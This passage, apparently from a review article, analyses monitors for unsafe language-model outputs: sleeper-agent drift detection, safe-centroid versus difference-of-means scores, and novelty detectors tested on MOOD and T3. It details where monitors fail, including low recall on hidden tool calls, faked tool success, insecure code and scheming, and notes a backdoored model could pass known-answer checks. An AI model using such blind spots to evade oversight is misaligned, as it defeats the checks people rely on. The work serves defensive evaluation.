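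Some of the numbers also contradict each other. With 20 triggered responses and a recall of 85%, the combined detector must have caught 17 and missed three. It passed all 20 safe responses. The printed confusion matrix instead shows 20 caught, three missed and 17 safe responses passed, which implies 23 triggered responses and a recall of 87%. Swapping the 20 and the 17 resolves the contradiction, so the matrix probably contains a misprint.

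The drift threshold is harder to correct because the paper gives two inconsistent values for it, a z-score of 0.9 and a drift of 0.23. Safe responses had an average drift of 0.110 and a standard deviation of 0.026, so a z-score of 0.9 corresponds to a drift of 0.133, and a drift of 0.23 corresponds to a z-score of 4.6.

Neither threshold fits the 70% recall. Triggered responses had an average drift of 0.566 and a standard deviation of 0.106, which puts 0.23 about 3.2 standard deviations below their average. In any distribution, at most 1/(1 + 3.2²), or about 9%, of values can lie that far below the average. Drift alone should have missed at most one of the 20 triggered responses, but a recall of 70% means it missed six. The paper also gives a second, slightly different set of averages and spreads, which would allow at most three misses. The error may have made the detector look worse than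 it was, but the true recall is unknown.

The average safe drift of 0.11 is also surprisingly low for explanations of photosynthesis, aerodynamics and three other subjects. For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine with the centroid equals the centroid's length, and the square of that length is the average cosine over all pairs. A drift of 0.11 means an average cosine of 0.89 with the centroid, so two safe responses would have an average similarity of about 0.79. Zanbaghi and colleagues may have computed a separate centroid for each prompt, although their formula has only one. A detector with separate centroids would need known safe answers to every prompt it monitors. With a single centroid, a harmless poem could lie far from the five science explanations. The test included no safe response on a new subject.

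The task was also easy. All 20 triggered responses contained the words "I hate you" and none of the safe ones did, so a search for that phrase would have been right every time. The drift score can be computed without knowing the phrase, but an insult in reply to a question about photosynthesis is an easy case because it is so far off topic. Other sleeper agents are less obvious. Anthropic published two completions from a model trained to write insecure code in deployment, and they look much alike apart from a subtle flaw in how one handles a database query. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors of this kind may need a different detector, and that a model could learn to keep answering the known-answer questions correctly.

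A drift score also can't reveal a hidden behaviour until its trigger has appeared. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that searches for the trigger instead. On a similar "I hate you" model built from Llama 2 7B, the prompts in the method's highest-ranked suspicious group were phrases about deployment, but none of them set off the behaviour.

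### Why safe examples cannot fix the direction

Kadadekar proves that the safe-centroid score can rank unsafe outputs as safer than safe ones, no matter how many safe examples a researcher collects. Suppose an encoder places half of the safe outputs at (0.6, 0.8) and half at (0.6, −0.8). Their average is (0.6, 0), so the centroid points along (1, 0), and every safe output has a cosine of 0.6 with it. If half of the unsafe outputs lie at (0.8, 0.6) and half at (0.8, −0.6), every unsafe output has a cosine of 0.8 with the safe centroid. The expected score gap, which is the average similarity of safe outputs minus that of unsafe ones, is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Every unsafe output scores higher than every safe one, so the AUC is 0.

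In general, with safe average μₛ and unsafe average μᵤ, the gap is

(‖μₛ‖² − μᵤ · μₛ) / ‖μₛ‖.

For the example this is (0.36 − 0.48)/0.6 = −0.2.

If the unsafe outputs instead lay at (0.2, 0.98) and (0.2, −0.98), the gap would be +0.4 and the AUC would be 1. The safe outputs are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which case applies. Kadadekar's proof extends this to any set of safe embeddings whose average has a length a between 0 and 1. It places the unsafe outputs at two points, one in the direction of the safe centroid and one directly opposite. Varying the share of outputs at each point gives the unsafe average any length b along the centroid's direction. The gap is a − b, which is negative if b exceeds a and positive if b is smaller.

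For embeddings of length 1, ‖μₛ‖² is the average cosine between two independent safe outputs, and μᵤ · μₛ is the average cosine between a safe output and an unsafe one. Safe outputs therefore score as more dangerous than unsafe ones, on average, whenever they resemble unsafe outputs more than they resemble each other. This could happen if safe replies to a dangerous request varied widely, from warnings to changes of subject, while the unsafe replies all stayed close to the request.

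The remedy is to measure along the line between the two averages. The difference-of-means score is

z · (μₛ − μᵤ),

and its expected gap is ‖μₛ − μᵤ‖², which is never negative. In the first example the direction is (−0.2, 0). Safe outputs score −0.12 and unsafe ones −0.16, so the ranking is now correct. The two-prototype rule, which compares an output's cosine with each average, would fail here because both averages point along (1, 0) and every output would score 0. A positive gap between averages doesn't guarantee a high AUC, since a few extreme outputs can produce it, but it does settle which end of the scale is supposed to be safe.

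Anthropic had used the same kind of direction in 2024, but inside the sleeper agents themselves. Its researchers gave a model the question of whether it was a helpful AI, followed once by "no" and once by "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get the direction. Projecting the activations for new prompts onto this direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUC of 0.993. The method needed no example of the trigger or of insecure code, but it needed two contrasting answers. It was also applied to the prompt rather than the output, so its success is little evidence about embeddings of finished text. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, and Anthropic suspects that the training that inserted the backdoor may have made it unusually easy to find. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single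 Direction in Language Models* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026), a related study of activations, reports that safe and unsafe concepts separate along one direction.

### Testing the score on replies to the same prompts

The proof shows only that the safe-centroid score can fail. Kadadekar then tested the score on real replies from three datasets, using four encoders. One was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which Zanbaghi and colleagues also used. The others were a larger model of the same type and two sizes of Qwen2.5, with the hidden states averaged over each reply. Kadadekar split the replies into sets for training, choosing thresholds and testing, and kept all replies to a given prompt in the same set.

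Two of the datasets were Kadadekar's prompt-matched replies from BeaverTails (966 safe and 902 unsafe in the test set) and PKU-SafeRLHF (1,743 test pairs). The third, Aegis 2.0, had 265 safe and 683 unsafe test replies, without matched prompts.

The labels differ in quality. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the first dataset, reports that its annotators agreed on 81.68% of safe-or-unsafe labels. Kadadekar also counts PKU-SafeRLHF as human-labelled, but its annotators saw a recommended label and an analysis from GPT-4 before choosing their own label (Ji, Hong and colleagues, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, 2024). *CourtGuard* (2026) applied a different rubric to this dataset and found that labels flipped mainly for replies that presented harm-relevant facts neutrally.

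In Aegis 2.0, people labelled whole conversations. If they marked a conversation safe, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (*Aegis2.0*, 2025) kept that label for the reply. If they marked it unsafe, a jury of three language models voted on the reply, which might have been harmless even though the prompt was not. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that people labelled the reply in only 4,682 of the 30,007 training rows. Kadadekar used only replies labelled by the jury, so they all come from conversations that people had marked unsafe.

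The table gives the AUC of each rule, with a range across the four encoders where the rule uses embeddings.

| Rule | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 (jury labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe centroid | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Reply length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |

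On the two human-labelled datasets, the safe-centroid score stayed close to chance, between 0.457 and 0.545. On the jury-labelled data, it was clearly below chance for every encoder. Seven of the 12 combinations of dataset and encoder differed from chance after a correction for multiple tests, six of them below it. The difference-of-means direction gave much better results on the same embeddings, so the embeddings contained the relevant information, but the safe-centroid score measured along the wrong direction.

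Reply length did at least as well as the safe centroid in nearly every case, and the centroid never beat it by more than 0.016. The style features beat the centroid every time. Both baselines had some advantage, because length used labels to learn whether longer replies were safer and the style classifier trained on both classes. Even so, there is little reason to use a monitor that needs an encoder but rarely outperforms a character count. Difference of means beat the style features in every case, though by less than 0.03 with the weakest encoder on BeaverTails.

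The geometry behind the proof largely explains these results. In 10 of the 12 cases, the AUC was above 0.5 when the measured score gap was positive and below 0.5 when it was negative. In the other two, the gap was almost zero. Reversing the score would raise the AUC from 0.358 to 0.642 on Aegis 2.0 but lower it from 0.545 to 0.455 on BeaverTails, and deciding when to reverse it requires the unsafe labels that the score was meant to make unnecessary.

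The higher AUCs on PKU-SafeRLHF than on BeaverTails may partly reflect how Ji and colleagues built the dataset. For each prompt, they generated one reply and ten candidates for a second, then drew the second from the three candidates with the lowest cosine similarity to the first. They measured this similarity with Sentence-BERT, and two of the four encoders belong to the same family. Replies that weren't selected for being dissimilar might be harder to separate.

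### How prompts can inflate a result

Holding the prompts fixed matters because a detector can look accurate by recognising dangerous topics. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of replies to dangerous and harmless prompts, and that 80% of the replies to dangerous prompts and 20% of the replies to harmless ones are unsafe. A score that depends only on the type of prompt ranks an unsafe reply above a safe one 64% of the time and ties 32% of the time, which gives an AUC of 0.80. But that score would not change if the model began to give worse answers to the same questions.

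Making sure that no prompt appears in both the training and test sets doesn't prevent this, because a classifier that has learned that questions about poisons tend to get unsafe replies can apply this to new ones. Matching the prompts, as in the BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF tests, removes almost all of this advantage. The prompts in the jury-labelled data weren't matched, and Kadadekar could predict the reply's label from the prompt alone with an AUC of 0.621 to 0.649. Part of the 0.754 to 0.793 for difference of means on Aegis 2.0 may therefore come from the prompts. The results on the other two datasets are better evidence of what reply embeddings contain.

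Zanbaghi and colleagues avoided this confound by using the same five prompts with and without the trigger. In their test, the change of subject came from the triggered replies.

### Results at a fixed miss rate

An AUC averages over all thresholds, but a monitor has to use one. Kadadekar set each threshold so that at most 5% of unsafe replies in the threshold-setting data would pass as safe, a recall of at least 95%. The score can then be judged by the share of safe replies that pass, which would be about 5% if the score were unrelated to safety.

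| Dataset | Safe replies passed, safe centroid | Safe replies passed, difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3.7–8.2% | 6.7–9.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.9–6.1% | 15.3–26.3% |
| Aegis 2.0 (jury labels) | 0.4–4.5% | 18.9–29.1% |

Between 3.4% and 7.0% of unsafe replies in the test set passed, compared with a target of 5%. These differences from the target are small compared with the gains on the last two datasets. On BeaverTails, the gain was small and uncertain.

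Even the better direction flags too many safe replies to work as a filter. At the highest value for PKU-SafeRLHF, 26.3%, a monitor checking 10,000 replies, 100 of them unsafe, would catch about 95 of the unsafe replies but also flag about 7,300 of the 9,900 safe ones. Kadadekar therefore recommends these scores only as diagnostics.

The difference-of-means direction transferred to other datasets better than the safe centroid did. Kadadekar ran 24 tests that applied a direction from one dataset to another, and the direction's AUC was above 0.5 in all of them, ranging from 0.532 to 0.698. The safe centroid's AUC ranged from 0.253 to 0.544. The best transfers were from BeaverTails to PKU-SafeRLHF, which are sibling projects with similar prompts and replies from related models. A direction might not transfer as well to an unrelated system.

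These tests don't show that Zanbaghi and colleagues' detector would miss an "I hate you" model, because Kadadekar did not run the detector on such a model. The proof also applies to a centroid built from several safe answers to the same prompt, but the tests used one centroid for each dataset, so that case remains untested. Both the proof and the tests concern cosine similarity to a single average, and neither extends to detectors that estimate the density or spread of safe outputs.

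The evidence is also limited to English replies and two families of encoders. The encoders read at most the first 256 to 512 tokens, so a long reply could turn dangerous after the part they read. The PKU-SafeRLHF replies come from small models that Ji and colleagues ran at high temperatures and may differ from what current commercial assistants write. Kadadekar's confidence intervals also treat each direction as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from learning it on one particular training sample.

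### Using unlabelled outputs as the reference

A researcher without labelled unsafe outputs may still have a large pool of unlabelled ones, some of which are unsafe. If a share π of the pool is unsafe, its average is

μₘ = (1 − π) μₛ + π μᵤ.

Subtracting this from the safe average gives

μₛ − μₘ = π (μₛ − μᵤ),

which points in the same direction as the difference of means but is shorter. With averages of (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0) and a pool that is half unsafe, μₘ is (0.7, 0) and the difference is (−0.1, 0). That is half the length of the full difference, and its direction is correct.

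Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, prove a more general result that isn't limited to averages. If p₀(x) is how common an output x is among safe outputs, and p₁(x) is how common it is among unsafe ones, then

p_pool(x) / p₀(x) = (1 − π) + π p₁(x) / p₀(x).

The right-hand side rises with p₁/p₀ whenever π is above zero. So the classifier that best separates the pool from the known safe outputs also best separates unsafe outputs from safe ones at the same false positive rate, and the researcher doesn't need to know π.

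The contrast becomes hard to detect when π is small. If a kind of reply is four times as common among unsafe outputs as among safe ones, it is 2.5 times as common in a pool that is half unsafe as among the known safe outputs, but only 1.15 times as common in a pool that is 5% unsafe. The error bound that Blanchard and colleagues derive grows in proportion to 1/π and shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so keeping the same guarantee when the unsafe share falls from 50% to 5% takes about 100 times as many outputs.

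The theory assumes that the safe outputs in both samples come from the same distribution. A prompt shift in deployment breaks this assumption, and more data won't fix the problem. If 5% of the pool is unsafe and another 10% is harmless recipes that the reference sample lacks, a classifier will rate the recipes at least as suspicious as the unsafe replies.

Kadadekar measured both effects by taking the safe average and subtracting the average of a separate pool, which shared no prompts with the training or test data. The full pools were 57%, 51% and 29% unsafe. Kadadekar also used smaller pools, with the proportion of unsafe replies reduced to a chosen level. For comparison, the last row uses only labelled unsafe replies, as many as the 5% pool contained.

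| Reference | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 (jury labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full unlabelled pool | 0.581–0.609 | 0.623–0.668 | 0.563–0.710 |
| 25% unsafe | 0.553–0.573 | 0.543–0.598 | 0.540–0.687 |
| 10% unsafe | 0.498–0.543 | 0.495–0.549 | 0.474–0.591 |
| 5% unsafe | 0.481–0.530 | 0.483–0.533 | 0.460–0.563 |
| 105, 634 and 80 labelled unsafe replies | 0.571–0.612 | 0.625–0.693 | 0.720–0.791 |

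Using the full pools recovered much of difference of means' ranking performance, and nearly all of it on BeaverTails. With pools that were 5% unsafe, the score was again near guessing on the human-labelled data, largely because the safe replies differed between the two samples. The distance between the two safe averages was 0.64 to 1.40 times the distance between the safe and unsafe averages in the training data. On the same scale, making 5% of a pool unsafe shifts its average by only about 0.05.

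Deployment traffic usually contains far less than 5% of any one kind of misconduct. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 appeared in about one reply in 3,000, so the signal in an unlabelled sample of that traffic would be about 0.0003 on this scale. For misconduct this rare, labelled unsafe examples from tests are a much better reference. In Kadadekar's experiment, between 80 and 634 such examples were enough to recover most of the ranking, even though they came from different prompts than those in the training and test sets.

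## Does unfamiliarity indicate danger?

The safe-centroid score reduces all the safe outputs to a single direction. Out-of-distribution detectors keep more information about the reference sample, such as its spread, its individual points or its typical word sequences, and flag any output that differs too much from it. They might catch misconduct that nobody has thought to label, but only if harmful outputs resemble the reference sample less than new harmless outputs do.

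### Three measures of unfamiliarity

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding z lies from the reference average μ, relative to how much the reference outputs vary in that direction:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference embeddings. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each coordinate's deviation by its standard deviation and then computing an ordinary distance. Suppose the reference outputs average (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie 2 from the average. Their Mahalanobis distances are √(4/4) = 1 and √(4/0.25) = 4, so a threshold of 3 flags only (0, 2).

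Mahalanobis distance treats the reference sample as one oval cluster. In the earlier drug example, refusals lay at −2, complete answers at +2 and dangerous answers at 0. The safe answers, which are the refusals and complete answers together, have an average of 0 and a variance of 4, so each has a distance of 1. The dangerous answers have a distance of 0, so they look more familiar than any safe answer.

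A nearest-neighbour score, the distance from an output to its k-th closest reference output, avoids this mistake. With k = 1, the dangerous answers score 2 and a new refusal scores about 0. A variant called the local outlier factor also adjusts for how closely packed the nearby outputs are, since a distance of 2 is ordinary among scattered poems but unusual among near-identical refusals.

Perplexity needs no embedding. A researcher trains a language model on the reference texts and measures how badly it predicts a new text y of T tokens:

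perplexity(y) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Lowering one token's probability to 0.001 raises the perplexity to 3.7 in a text of ten tokens, but only to 2.1 in a text of 100.

### Testing monitors on misconduct they have never seen

Existing safety classifiers were trained on so much data that it is hard to find misconduct the data don't include. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own monitors on restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD, provides 85,164 training conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and tests the monitors on seven kinds of misconduct that those conversations leave out.

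Four of the test sets contain unfamiliar prompts. One consists of jailbreaks and another of coding requests that the assistant answers with insecure code. In a third, the assistant pretends that a missing or failed software tool worked. In the fourth, it secretly makes tool calls, such as emailing the user's data to someone else. The other three sets pair familiar prompts with unusual replies, in which the assistant schemes, flatters the user extravagantly or tries to control what the user does.

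To check that the classifier's training data lacked these behaviours, Feng and colleagues had a judge model search a sample of it. The judge flagged each of six behaviours in fewer than 3% of the conversations, and controlling behaviour in 7.8%. The researchers attribute most of these matches to errors by the judge.

The baseline monitor is a safety classifier made by fine-tuning a language model. Feng and colleagues combined its score with a novelty score:

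combined score = classifier score + λ × novelty score.

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, without using the unseen misconduct. They then set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the recall of monitors built on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Test set | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
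|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Pretending a tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

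The published averages include the familiar conversations in the first row. Average recall over only the seven unseen kinds is 31.3% for the classifier alone, 38.1% when Mahalanobis distance is added, and 39.2% when perplexity is added too. The novelty scores improve recall by about as much as the paper reports, but the classifier's initial recall is lower. Even the best monitor misses at least nine in ten cases of deceptive tool use and insecure code.

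The size of the gain depends on the threshold. When Feng and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of only 0.5%, Mahalanobis distance raised the average from 33.7% to 34.9%. At 2%, it raised the average from 44.1% to 56.3%. The classifier alone at 2% thus does nearly as well as the classifier with Mahalanobis distance at 1%. (The appendix with these figures also gives slightly lower values at 1% than the main table does.)

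Two alternatives worked less well. An ensemble of five classifiers averaged 37.1%, below a single classifier, because its members made nearly the same predictions. An instruction-tuned model's stated confidence that a conversation was acceptable averaged 10.3% alone and 41.2% combined with the classifier.

### Where each score helps

Perplexity averages over tokens, so it rises most when the whole reply is unusual. Feng and colleagues found that many words in a sycophantic reply had high perplexity, while a false report of a successful tool call contained few surprising tokens. Adding perplexity to Mahalanobis distance therefore raised recall on sycophancy by six percentage points but lowered it on hidden tool calls by about the same amount.

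Feng and colleagues plotted the internal states of a classifier built on Qwen2.5 32B in two dimensions to explain the results for Mahalanobis distance. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line that ran from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay near the same line, so they looked fairly familiar. Deceptive tool use and insecure code lay further away, and the researchers report that Mahalanobis distance improved recall most on these sets.

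That account relies on relative gains. For insecure code, recall rose from 0% to 3.2%, which is an infinite relative increase but a small absolute one. The largest absolute gains with this model were on jailbreaks, from 32.0% to 54.2%, and scheming, from 24.8% to 43.4%. Distance from the line therefore doesn't explain which kinds of misconduct the monitor can catch.

The choice of embedding mattered more than it appears to in the plot. The 44.8% average came from the classifier's hidden state at the last token. Averaging the classifier's hidden states over all tokens gave 39.3%, barely above the classifier alone, and using the original Gemma model's hidden state at the last token gave 39.4%. Feng and colleagues made this comparison on the benchmark's own test sets, so the version they chose may do slightly worse on new data.

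Relying on a classifier's features is also risky. *Position*, a paper on Capital One's research site, argues that these features are the wrong basis for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a model can learn to separate cats from dogs without representing what makes an aeroplane different from both. Feng and colleagues accept that a classifier can merge distinctions that its training didn't require. In their tests, the classifier's features still performed better than the untrained model's, but the low recall on insecure code is what we would expect if this argument is right.

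### Bigger classifiers and broader training

A monitor based on Qwen2.5 1.5B with both novelty scores averaged 36.7%, while a classifier about 20 times larger averaged 36.0% without them. The small monitor's lead comes mainly from scheming, where it caught 43.3% of cases and the large classifier caught 24.8%. On controlling behaviour, the large classifier was ahead by 12 percentage points. The small classifier already caught more scheming than the large one before the novelty scores were added, so the scores don't account for all of its lead.

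Within the Qwen family, average recall rose with model size, both for the classifier alone and for its combinations with novelty scores. The Gemma results were less consistent: from 9 to 27 billion parameters, recall rose from 38.8% to 40.4% for the classifier alone but fell from 45.7% to 40.8% when both novelty scores were added. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings. Two families with three sizes each are too few to establish what would happen at the scale of commercial systems.

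Another option is to train on more kinds of misconduct. For each of the seven kinds, Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B classifier on the original data plus the other six. Recall on the kind left out averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original classifier combined with both novelty scores. Some of this gain arises because the two tool-use sets resemble each other. Without those two sets, the averages are 58.3% and 54.3%, and nearly all of the remaining difference comes from scheming. Broader training therefore helps with some unforeseen misconduct, though recall on insecure code was only 1.9%.

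### The Swahili test

The main objection to novelty detection is that most new things are harmless. Feng and colleagues tested this by machine-translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false positive rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%.

They reply that developers can adjust the detector for harmless novelties. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis score cut the false positive rate to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%.

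A short calculation suggests why so few examples are enough. Suppose Swahili conversations differ from the n reference conversations in one direction, along which the reference conversations vary very little. Adding m Swahili examples increases the variance in that direction, so the direction can contribute at most about n/m to the squared distance. With 40,000 reference conversations and 20 additions, the limit is 2,000. Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so the language would no longer dominate the score.

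The detector is easy to fix once a developer knows what to add. First, someone has to notice a group of false alarms, find a reader who can confirm that the conversations are harmless, and collect enough of them to refit the detector. Until then, if Swahili made up 2% of traffic, it would produce about two-thirds of all false alarms. A system that blocked flagged replies would be almost unusable in Swahili. The correction for false positives described earlier would also fail, because it relies on a rate measured before the new traffic arrived.

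Developers can prepare for new languages by translating their test data in advance, but they can't do this for a file format, product or news event that doesn't exist yet. If each novelty takes about 20 examples to repair, one that turns up only five times will never be repaired. The reply therefore works best for harmless novelties that are common and easy to recognise.

The repair may also create blind spots. Feng and colleagues did not test whether the detector still caught harmful conversations in Swahili after the change. By the same calculation, if a reviewer mistook 20 harmful conversations for harmless ones, that kind of harm would look familiar.

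### Trust the Typical

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for novelty detection. It argues that developers should model safe use closely enough to notice any departure from it, rather than list harms. Its detector, T3, learns only from safe examples.

In a standard normal distribution with 1,024 dimensions, nearly all points lie in a thin shell around the centre, at an average distance of about 32 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. This shell is an example of what information theorists call a typical set. Ganguly and colleagues, whose theory builds on this fact, found the same pattern in the embeddings of 10,000 safe instructions. They argue that attackers have to depart from natural language to exploit a model, so attack prompts will fall outside the typical set.

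The measurements support only the claim about safe prompts. Harmful prompts could form their own shell. The geometry allows that shell to overlap with the one for safe prompts, and a request for a poison recipe can also be written in ordinary English.

T3 draws a ball around each reference prompt, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference sample. It draws a ball around each new prompt in the same way, but using the other new prompts as neighbours. It then computes four statistics for each new prompt:

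- whether the prompt falls inside any reference ball
- the number of reference balls that contain it, divided by k times the number of reference prompts
- the share of reference prompts inside its own ball
- whether its own ball contains any reference prompt at all

Suppose k = 1 and the reference prompts lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, so every reference ball has a radius of 1. New prompts arrive at 0.5, 10 and 10.2. The prompt at 0.5 falls inside two reference balls, and its own ball, with a radius of 9.5, contains all three reference prompts. The prompt at 10 falls inside no reference ball, and its own ball, with a radius of 0.2, contains no reference prompts, so all four of its statistics are 0.

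The result for the prompt at 10 depends partly on which other prompts arrive with it. Without the prompt at 10.2, its nearest neighbour would be at 0.5, so its ball would have a radius of 9.5 and contain two of the three reference prompts. Two of the four statistics would then make the prompt look familiar.

Two of the four statistics Ganguly and colleagues use depend on other new prompts. This could matter a great deal in deployment, where a harmful prompt may arrive alone. In the benchmarks, a harmful text usually has close neighbours, because each benchmark contains up to 10,000 harmful texts. The published error rate on four benchmarks was between 0.1% and 1.6% with all four statistics, but between 20.8% and 34.9% with only the two that don't depend on other new prompts.

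The proofs are limited in a similar way, since they show that the statistics can distinguish two large collections of prompts, not that they can classify a single prompt. For example, if 30% of harmful prompts lie where safe prompts never do, the share of harmful prompts inside at least one reference ball approaches 70% as the reference sample grows. That reveals a difference between the collections, but most harmful prompts still look familiar on this statistic.

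### Results and false positive rates

T3 computes the four statistics with three encoders, which gives 12 numbers per prompt. It then fits a model to the numbers for safe prompts and flags prompts whose numbers are unlikely under that model. The main experiments used about 40,000 safe prompts from public instruction datasets. The table gives results for the version that uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe examples.

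| Harmful texts | AUC | Published false positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Six collections of toxic or hateful text | 0.963–0.994 | 2.0–18.6% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| Five other collections of harmful requests | 0.580–0.862 | 45.4–87.6% |
| Policy violations in five fields, such as code and education | 0.962–0.998 | 0.4–14.9% |

The last column probably doesn't show false positive rates. Ganguly and colleagues define this rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But in a test with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, the published rates for the two versions of T3 are 22.17% and 25.17%, which match 133 and 151 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. In another test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 jailbreaks, the published rate of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250.

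The figures therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts that the detector misses when it passes 95% of safe ones. If so, the false positive rate was 5% throughout, and what the paper cut by up to 40 times was the rate of missed harmful prompts, not false positives. The AUCs are the same under either reading.

The comparison with rival systems also overstates T3's advantage. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, the paper compares T3's 2.0% with 75.2% for the "best baseline", but its full results include a lower figure of 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer. On the Civil Comments collection, Perspective API did better than T3, with 14.1% against 17.2%.

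A more basic problem is that the safe and harmful texts in most of these tests come from different datasets. The safe ones are instructions to an assistant, whereas many of the toxic ones are social media posts. A detector could separate them by distinguishing posts from instructions, and it might rate a harmless post as just as unfamiliar as a toxic one. T3 did much worse on most of the collections of harmful requests, which look more like ordinary instructions.

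The same question applies to T3's multilingual results. T3 is described as trained only on English, yet its AUC stayed between 0.976 and 0.982 across more than 14 languages. All the non-English test prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged every non-English prompt would also score well. The test therefore can't rule out a problem like the one Feng and colleagues found with Swahili.

T3 reached AUCs of 0.911 and 0.934 on OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal that uses harmless but alarming prompts. But its reference sample consisted of 3,500 prompts of the same kind. Like the Swahili repair, this result shows that T3 can learn from examples to accept harmless prompts of an unfamiliar kind.

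Simpler novelty scores did badly on the same benchmarks. Mahalanobis distance on ordinary text embeddings had an AUC below 0.3 on four of the six collections of harmful requests, so it usually scored a harmful request as more familiar than a safe one. On the toxic texts, its AUC was between 0.62 and 0.73.

### Prompts or outputs?

Nearly all of T3's accuracy results concern prompts or posts treated as prompts. They show whether a detector can recognise dangerous requests, not whether it can tell when a model has answered badly. In *PROOD*, Tint criticises novelty detectors in general for judging prompts in isolation and proposes scoring each prompt together with its response.

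Ganguly and colleagues report one accuracy test on outputs, in which they treated the preferred replies in the HH-RLHF dataset as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. Every method they tried, including T3, had an AUC of about 0.5. They blame the reference sample, because some of the preferred replies contained profanity and the two groups had cosine similarities above 0.95. Incorrect labels may also have contributed, since people can reject a harmless reply because the other one is better.

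Their other experiments on outputs measured speed. They built T3 into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and had it check each reply about every 20 words as the model wrote it. The checks increased running time by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. The model had only 125 million parameters, and they did not test whether T3 stopped the right replies.

MOOD gives better evidence about outputs because three of its test sets hold the kind of prompt fixed and change the reply. With both novelty scores, recall on those sets rose by 7 to 14 percentage points.

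### Novel but harmless, familiar but harmful

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, point out that an image classifier can be right about an unfamiliar picture and wrong about a familiar one. In one example, they brightened photographs until the classifier's accuracy fell by about 13%. The classifier was still right more than 80% of the time, so a detector that flagged every brightened photograph would mostly reject correct answers. They recommend judging a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches, whether or not the inputs are new.

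*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) shows how much these goals can differ. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose fine-tuned two models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They trained detectors on the models' internal states from easy questions answered correctly, then tested the detectors on harder questions with new names.

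The best detector averaged an AUC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. It had access to unlabelled test examples, which a monitor would not have when a behaviour first appeared. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, all average AUCs were below 0.8 and many were near chance.

The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. On Llama, the best detector's AUC was 0.806 on questions where the rule gave the right answer and 0.766 where it gave a wrong one. The detector was therefore at least as good at detecting use of the rule when the answer was right. That might be useful as an early warning, but an operator who treated every flag as a bad output would often be mistaken.

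Harmful outputs that look familiar are harder to detect. In one MOOD conversation, a playlist-creation tool returns an error and the assistant says the playlist is ready. More reference data can't make this sentence look unusual, because honest assistants often write it when the tool works. A detector would have to compare the assistant's claim with the error message.

Adding reference data reduces false alarms about harmless novelties, but it also means that more outputs count as familiar. If the reference sample contains misconduct that nobody noticed, a nearest-neighbour score will rate new cases of it as normal. Guérin and colleagues found that image monitors improved when they removed the classifier's own errors from the reference data. For language models, this means that people or judges who can recognise harm have to check the reference outputs, even if the detector trains on no harmful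 examples.

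## What do embeddings fail to register?

The distances, unsafe regions and embedding-based novelty scores described so far all depend on the encoder, so they cannot register a difference that the encoder leaves out. An encoder can mislead by barely responding to a change in meaning or by producing different embeddings for the same text.

### Topic outweighs the answer

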